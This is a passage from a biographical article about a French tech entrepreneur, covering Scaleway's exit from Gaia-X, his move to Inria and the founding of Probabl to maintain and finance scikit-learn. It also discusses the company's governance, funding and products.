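### Founding Gaia-X

Gaia-X was meant to help reverse that decline. The German and French economy ministers, Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire, launched it in June 2020 with 22 founding members, including Scaleway. Its official aims were data sovereignty and "interoperability and portability", meaning that customers should be able to combine services from different providers and move between them.

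Each provider would publish a standard description of its service, including data protection, security and technical interfaces. Certifiers would check the description where necessary, and a shared catalogue would list it. A hospital could then search for storage that complied with European data-protection law and worked with the software it already had.

Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced in September 2020 that "We will build a European cloud" and that it would be based on Gaia-X. According to Lechelle, some people spoke of an "Airbus of the cloud" and others of a federation of existing services.

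Lechelle sat on the board, which met weekly. Almost ten Scaleway employees gave part of their time in the first year and helped build the demonstrator for the 2020 summit. He recalled that the French founders included three cloud providers, while the German founders were mostly industrial companies, such as BMW and Volkswagen, that used non-European clouds. He threatened to leave if non-European companies gained a place in the board's governance, and says he once had to use his veto.

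In April 2021 the board admitted 212 new members from around the world. Lechelle had wanted to exclude companies with a foreign government among their shareholders, naming Palantir and Huawei as examples. In public he was more positive, saying in Scaleway's *GAIA-X evolutions* that it was "very satisfying to see the association up and running". Two months later, members elected a new board without him. OVHcloud was the only cloud provider left on it, alongside four telecoms operators and three trade associations whose members included non-European companies.

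### The withdrawal

By October, Lechelle had told Politico that "the pure intent of Gaia-X is unlikely to be achieved", a remark repeated in Data Center Dynamics' *EU’s Gaia-X initiative suffering chaos and infighting*. On 18 November 2021, the first day of the Gaia-X summit, Scaleway announced that it would not renew its membership. It blamed a "polarisation paradox" that reinforced "an unbalanced playing field", according to Computer Weekly's *Gaia-X founding member Scaleway exits project over misgivings about its future direction*.

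Lechelle explained that the hyperscalers could afford to send specialists to every technical committee, where they submitted more proposals and comments than smaller companies could answer. Gaia-X held about 100 meetings a month, and Scaleway had assigned five or six engineers out of 200 to the project, according to InCyber's *Scaleway slams the door on Gaia-X*. Lechelle feared that the resulting standards would suit the dominant companies and let them present themselves as contributors to European sovereignty.

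InCyber reported that American and Chinese companies sat on the board without voting rights. Lechelle made a different complaint in Computer Weekly's *Growing pains*, saying that European governance had survived on paper but that the outsiders' influence was "largely indirect and tactical".

He also criticised the draft of Gaia-X's strictest certification label for services. He thought its promise of "a strong degree of control over vendor lock-in" was too vague, and pointed out that Gaia-X had not dealt with egress fees. This was a good point, since a service can use open interfaces and still be expensive to leave. His complaint that the draft did not mention "extraterritoriality" was weaker, because the draft required "immunity to non-European laws", which is much the same thing.

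Lechelle wanted binding EU law instead of another voluntary scheme. He cited SWIPO, an association that had written codes of conduct for switching cloud providers. Google and Microsoft had not signed up any services, and Amazon had signed up three. Scaleway left SWIPO and the cloud trade association CISPE, and turned to EUCLIDIA, an alliance of European technology companies. The EU's Data Act of 2023 later provided for phasing out switching charges.

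### The replies, and Gaia-X since

Francesco Bonfiglio, then chief executive of Gaia-X, answered that its rules were open to all and complied with EU competition law. The Commission's competition department had just approved the rules. Rene Buest, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said Gaia-X had never set out to compete with the hyperscalers and needed their technology. OVHcloud stayed in Gaia-X, saying it was not the time to give up.

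The most detailed defence of Gaia-X came from people building open-source cloud software for it. Urban, Kronlage-Dammers and colleagues (2021), in *SCS*, argued that common standards take longer than decisions by one dominant company but work better in the long run. They wrote that American providers could contribute to the lower levels of certification, but only platforms under full European operational control could meet the highest. They conceded that little had visibly been implemented yet and that the labels neglected open technology. The French provider Clever Cloud also stayed in Gaia-X, but called Scaleway's exit a "wake-up call" and said that Gaia-X had looked down on legitimate concerns.

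Bonfiglio later moved closer to Lechelle's view of what went wrong. In AI Now Institute's *Why Europe’s Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, he says the mistake was allowing lobbies inside and outside the association "to remove or dilute requirements". Unlike Lechelle, who wanted to restrict who could join, he still defends open membership as legally necessary and right. The drawback of Lechelle's departure was that it removed one of the critics from the working groups, although he replied that Scaleway had had no leverage there for months.

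Gaia-X has never built a data centre and sells no cloud services. In *Europe’s big bet on the cloud remains without a data centre*, Soldavini identifies Gaia-X's main result as the Trust Framework, a set of rules on who may join a "data space" and on what conditions. In a data space, companies exchange data without handing it all to one central platform. Digital clearing houses, run by companies such as Aruba in Italy and T-Systems in Germany, check each participant's identity and compliance. A 2025 release called Danube lets each data space add its own rules, and aerospace and nuclear power were the first industries to test it.

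Polytechnique Insights' *Gaia-X* (2025) counts more than 180 data spaces. German Foreign Policy's *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)* reports that CISPE, the association that Scaleway had left, promised to adapt about 3,000 European services to the Gaia-X requirements, though the German software company Nextcloud withdrew. Gaia-X has therefore produced working rules, which is roughly what its defenders said it was for, but it has not reduced Europe's dependence on American clouds. Soldavini points out that European rules may end up governing services that run in American data centres.

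### Departure and succession

News of Lechelle's departure came out on 20 December 2022, and his profile lists January 2023 as the end of the job. The business directory Zonebourse gives 17 May 2023 as both his end date and the start date of his successor, Damien Lucas. The January date is almost certainly right, because *Damien Lucas*, a page on Scaleway's ai-PULSE conference site, states that Lucas joined in "early 2023", and Lechelle was working at the research institute Inria by April. The May date may reflect a later registration of the change. Lechelle's profile gives no reason for his departure.

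Lucas had co-founded Anevia, a video-software company. He said he wanted Scaleway to become "the next hyperscaler", and at the end of 2023 Scaleway installed what it called the largest AI computing capacity in the European cloud. De Bermingham was also replaced, and by March 2024 Aude Durand, an Iliad executive, was president of Scaleway, according to iliad (2024).

In July 2026, Airbus chose Scaleway to host some of its most sensitive applications, as reported in Clubic's *Le Français Scaleway a convaincu Airbus* (2026). In October, Scaleway (2026) announced an AI supercomputer in Sweden, its first outside France.

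## Probabl and the financing of scikit-learn, since 2023

Lechelle moved from Scaleway to Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, where he was entrepreneur in residence from April to September 2023. Inria had supported the machine-learning library scikit-learn for more than a decade and needed a business plan for it. Lechelle's residency led to Probabl, a company that maintains the free library and sells products and services around it.

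### A prediction from a table

Scikit-learn is a collection of methods for finding patterns in data, mostly in tables, and using those patterns to make predictions. For example, a factory that has recorded the age and vibration of six pumps, and whether each broke down in the following month, could use it to predict whether another pump will break down.

| Pump | Age (years) | Vibration (mm/s) | Broke down |
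|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | No |
| B | 3 | 2 | No |
| C | 4 | 1 | No |
| D | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| E | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| F | 9 | 4 | No |

A seventh pump is eight years old and vibrates at 5 mm/s. One simple method, k-nearest neighbours, bases its prediction on the most similar pumps in the table. With k set to 3, and a year of age counting as much as 1 mm/s of vibration, the nearest pumps are D, E and F. Two of the three broke down, so the method predicts a breakdown, with an estimated probability of two thirds.

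In scikit-learn, the programmer uses the command `fit` to supply the six known cases and `predict` to get the answer for the seventh. The library's other prediction methods use the same two commands, so the factory could switch to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, by changing a line or two. Scikit-learn can also fill gaps in a table and test a method on cases the programmer has held back.

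Banks use such methods to detect fraud, and manufacturers use them to plan maintenance. Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan's AI raises €13m seed* (2025) also names Booking.com and BNP Paribas among the library's users.

### Why the money was hard to find

Scikit-learn began in 2007 and launched publicly in 2010. Volunteers wrote much of it. Gaël Varoquaux, an Inria researcher and one of its founders, spent years raising money for paid developers, first from research grants and then from corporate sponsors.

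In his account of Probabl's creation, Varoquaux writes that software companies make fortunes from competitive advantages, from selling access to data, or from customers who cannot easily leave. Scikit-learn's developers had instead committed to keeping the library independent and easy to install and use. He writes that commercial products such as Splunk and Amazon's SageMaker build on such libraries and profit without helping the open-source projects. Each company benefits from the maintenance whether or not it pays. Senior managers also had little reason to think about scikit-learn, because they did not know it as a brand and it did not appear in their budgets.

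The French government had a different reason to pay. It wanted to keep some technological autonomy in handling sensitive data. Around 2021 it approached Inria and offered what Varoquaux calls "dozens of millions of Euros" to build a wider set of tools around scikit-learn. The formal mandate followed in May 2022. The mandate was for open software covering the whole cycle of data and models, according to Caulier's 2025 report in Le Monde, *Software Heritage et Scikit-learn, ou la « bibliothèque d'Alexandrie » du code source*.

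The project became P16, named after Measure 16 of the national AI strategy. Souihel (2025), in *P16*, describes it as a five-year initiative. It concerns digital commons, which are software or data that a community maintains and everyone may use.

### From Inria to a company

The government also wanted private investment and a plan for when its own money ran out. "This is not what I'm good at," Varoquaux writes, and he and his colleagues then began talking to Lechelle. Lechelle told Sifted that "there was a desire to place it in an economic model", so "they came to me, an entrepreneur".

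Lechelle dates Probabl's start to September 2023. According to Sifted, he had 12 co-founders, most of them people from Inria who had worked on scikit-learn. Probabl counts 14 founders in all, one more than Sifted.

In February 2024, Inria's whole scikit-learn team moved to Probabl. Adrin Jalali, a core developer in Berlin, joined them, and by June nine people at Probabl worked on open source. Varoquaux stayed a civil servant. After a conflict-of-interest review that "took a long long time", he received permission to spend a tenth of his time advising Probabl. Inria still paid his whole salary, but he owned a small number of founder's shares in Probabl.

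Probabl is the commercial half of P16, a public programme that also supports libraries unrelated to scikit-learn. According to a presentation by P16 (2025), Inria finds promising libraries, prepares them for industrial use and tries them out with companies. Probabl then develops the libraries further and sells products, services and training.

### The three colleges

Probabl is a mission-driven company, which means its statutes bind it to a social purpose besides profit. Probabl describes that purpose as developing and maintaining a complete set of open-source data-science tools "to benefit France, the EU and the rest of the World". French law requires an independent body to check whether such a company pursues its mission, but a company that fails mainly risks losing the mission-driven label.

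The stronger protection is probably the voting structure that Lechelle drafted. It divides both the shares and the board into three electoral colleges:

- outside investors
- founders and employees
- public institutions

In an ordinary start-up, each funding round gives new investors more votes, until they can outvote the founders. Colleges can prevent this if each one keeps a fixed weight however much the investors put in. Varoquaux writes that the structure "ensures a balance of power", but he does not say what each college can block. If the public college has a veto, it can stop a sale to a foreign company, but if two colleges can outvote the third, investors and founders could agree to the sale against the State's wishes.

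Lechelle had been writing about such problems with two INSEAD professors, Theos Evgeniou and Ludo Van der Heyden. Their INSEAD Knowledge article *What All Tech Start-Ups Need to Succeed* advises founders to seek experienced board members from the first day and to think "two boards ahead". They warn that by the second or third large funding round, the founders have usually lost their majority and investors may have changed the mission. Lechelle followed this advice closely with the colleges, which he planned before any large investor arrived.

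The article uses Snips as a bad example. It calls the board that came out of the company's first funding round mostly "cosmetic". When the consumer business failed to take off, some shareholders wanted a quick, cheap sale. New investors financed the move to business customers, but the next board could not steer the company either, and Snips came close to bankruptcy several times. This account is much rougher than the one in Lechelle's career profile, and it blames the board rather than the management, which included Lechelle.

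The second article, INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, deals with November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The article argues that OpenAI's founders had set the board up to fail. A single board governed both a non-profit and its profit-making subsidiary, with the same mission for both and no seat for investors such as Microsoft. Probabl's structure avoids these faults by giving investors a voice and defining a specific mission of maintaining software.

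Probabl fits the advice less well in other respects. The OpenAI article says that a corporate mission "is not set in stone", but Probabl has written its commitment to open source into its bylaws. The article also calls it a challenge that start-up founders are often owners, directors and managers at once, as Lechelle has been at Probabl. It warns that divided founders can be "near fatal" to a board, a larger risk with 13 or 14 founders than with three. Lechelle told INSEAD Knowledge that founders should ask whether they are willing to give up absolute power for the mission. At Probabl he gave up some power to the other colleges but kept the top job.

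### What Probabl sells

According to Probabl, by the spring of 2025 about ten of its people maintained open-source libraries, partly with sponsors' money, another ten worked on products, four provided consulting, and three ran training and certification. The consulting was mostly about knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Mnemotix, a small company that Probabl had bought, specialised in these, so much of the early service income probably had little to do with scikit-learn.

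The certification programme has associate, professional and expert levels. Techli reports that Kryterion, a testing company, delivers the exams. Sponsors pay for open-source work directly, and Varoquaux wanted them to set its priorities jointly with the community.

Probabl's main product is Skore. Skore's *Elevate ML Development with Built-in Recommended Practices* describes a free, open-source library that produces reports on models, and an online service, Skore Hub, where a team shares its work. Probabl charges for Skore Hub. In the pump example, a report from the library could show how many breakdowns the model would have missed and whether age or vibration mattered more.

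Varoquaux had ruled out "open core" for scikit-learn itself. In that model, a company gives away a basic version and reserves the better features for paying customers, so it has a reason to leave the free version incomplete. He also ruled out dual licensing, in which customers pay to avoid the restrictions of a free licence. Lechelle, who had once held back the code of OpenIDFA, likewise told Sifted, "We won't change the licence." Probabl would instead charge for things that volunteers rarely want to build, such as access controls and help with regulation.

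Under the promise, Probabl can still use something close to open core for Skore, which has a free library and a paid hub. This is less of a problem than it would be for scikit-learn, because nobody needs Skore to run a scikit-learn model. Lechelle told The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* that customers could stop paying and go back to managing the open-source tools themselves. They would lose the hub but keep their models. Outside developers had no such option when Snips closed its console.

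Skore competes with larger platforms such as Databricks and Dataiku. Lechelle argues that it also has a market apart from generative AI, because large language models either cannot handle tables of numbers or do so in a "massively inefficient" way. That is a reasonable objection to running millions of bank transactions through a language model. But language models can now write and run scikit-learn code, which may increase use of the library while reducing demand for Skore, a product that guides people through the same work.

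### Investors and the State

Probabl raised €5.5 million in 2024 from Mozilla Ventures and others, according to French Tech Journal. In October 2025 it raised another €13 million, for a total of €18.5 million. The venture-capital firm Serena and the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, which uses scikit-learn, co-led the second round. Mozilla Ventures and French Tech Souveraineté, a state investment fund, also took part. Lechelle called the €18.5 million the largest seed funding in Europe for a company selling open-source software, though that record depends on adding the two rounds together.

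Probabl had about 35 employees in late 2025. If each costs €100,000 a year, the €13 million would last a little under four years without any sales.

Most venture investors were hard to convince. "They thought it would be too complicated politically," Lechelle told Sifted, referring to joint ownership with the French State and Inria. He replied that Probabl aimed to succeed "like any commercial enterprise" and that nothing stopped it from being extremely ambitious.

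This answers the worry that Probabl might behave like a public agency, but investors also need to sell their shares one day. Snips was sold to an American company, and the State would have good reason to oppose a similar sale of Probabl, which it supports to protect French autonomy. A stock-market listing would avoid the problem, but only if Probabl grew far beyond its present size. The investors' doubts were sensible, although a fund that uses scikit-learn every day stands to gain more from Probabl than just a return on its shares.

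### How much of scikit-learn Probabl controls

Lechelle calls Probabl the "official and exclusive operator" of scikit-learn, while Probabl describes itself more narrowly as the "official brand operator". The brand lets Probabl issue official certificates and recruit sponsors in the library's name. It does not give Probabl ownership of the code, which anyone may copy, change and sell under the licence. Varoquaux says a community governs scikit-learn, and according to P16 the library has more than 2,900 contributors.

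Probabl has more practical influence over scikit-learn than formal power. Its employees include most of the library's core developers, and one of them, Jérémie du Boisberranger, prepared several releases. Volunteers can propose features, but someone has to review them, and paid staff have more time to do so. Probabl could therefore shape the library by choosing what its staff work on. It published its priorities for 2024.

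Probabl has also helped to pay developers elsewhere. One of its first acts was to apply for a grant for a scikit-learn developer at another company, Quansight, with none of the money passing through Probabl. More independent maintainers of this kind would protect scikit-learn if Probabl failed or changed direction. The licence guarantees the code would survive, but the project would lose a large part of its paid staff.

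Probabl often cites downloads as evidence of scikit-learn's importance. The published total rose from 2.5 billion in October 2025 to 3.5 billion in the profile that Stackforce stored in June 2026. That increase averages about 125 million downloads a month, compared with 45 million a month in late 2024.

Download figures count how many times a file is copied from a public server. Many of those copies go to machines that reinstall all their software for every test. A team of five whose test server reinstalls scikit-learn 50 times a day generates 12,500 downloads in a year of 250 working days. Automated coding tools also install it repeatedly, which may explain part of the recent rise. Downloads show that a great deal of software depends on scikit-learn, but they don't measure how many people use it, let alone how many would pay.

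### Probabl in 2026

Varoquaux became chief science officer in January 2026, as he announced in *Stepping up as probabl's CSO to supercharge scikit-learn and its ecosystem* (2026). He wrote that two thirds of Probabl's founders were contributors to scikit-learn and that the new investment would speed up its development. Recent releases had added support for graphics processors and made some models much faster. Probabl has also announced work with Intel to speed up the library on Intel's hardware.

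Skore's commercial progress is less clear. In October 2025 Lechelle said that the product would go on sale in early 2026 and that a pharmaceutical company, a bank and a luxury-goods company, none of which he named, were testing it. The well-known companies mentioned in press reports use the free library and are not necessarily customers of Probabl. Lechelle's profile of June 2026 still described the company as "now building" Skore, so the launch may have been delayed or covered only part of the product.

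Lechelle's title has varied too. The June profile gives "Chairman & CEO", while his 2026 biography for PyCon DE calls him executive president and chairman. In October 2026, *From research to startup* on the podcast Code for Thought introduced him as president and co-founder. None of these sources mentions another chief executive. The most likely explanation is translation, since Le Monde had called him *président-directeur général*, a French title that combines chairman and chief executive. There is no sign that Probabl has handed daily management to someone else, although the newest title would also fit that.

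According to a 2025 biography for OpenForum Europe, Lechelle also advises the investment committees of France 2030, the French state's investment plan, as a digital expert. P16 and French Tech Souveraineté are part of the same plan, so he would need to stay out of any decision that affects Probabl or its competitors.

### The case for open technology

Lechelle told a Paris conference in late 2024 that "AI should be a white box, not a black box," and that people should be able to use it on their own devices. A white box is a system whose workings users can inspect. Scikit-learn is one in the sense that anyone can read its code, but the models people build with it may still be hard to follow, since a random forest can contain hundreds of trees.

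His online text ouvertarisme.fr, named after *ouvert*, French for "open", applies the idea to digital sovereignty. Lechelle argues that countries and companies should adopt open technology to reduce their dependence on suppliers, and measure their resilience with the Indice de Résilience Numérique (digital resilience index) so that they can manage the dependence that remains. He also supports EuroStack, a campaign for European alternatives at every level of computing, from chips and data centres to applications. The PyCon DE biography describes such frameworks as "adopted at European level" but does not name the adopters.

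This programme is broader than the binding rules he demanded when Scaleway left Gaia-X, but it has a weakness, because hyperscalers can use open software too. If a French hospital runs scikit-learn on Amazon's SageMaker, Amazon earns the money and American authorities may be able to demand the data. The hospital would be just as dependent on an American cloud, even though the French State had helped to pay for the library.

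Lechelle's best answer is that the hospital could move its models to a European provider's servers with few changes, unlike software tied to a proprietary Amazon service. A resilience index could also alert the hospital to its dependence. But neither portable models nor an index would give it a European cloud good enough to move to, so his argument depends on EuroStack, the most expensive part of the programme and the part Probabl can influence least.
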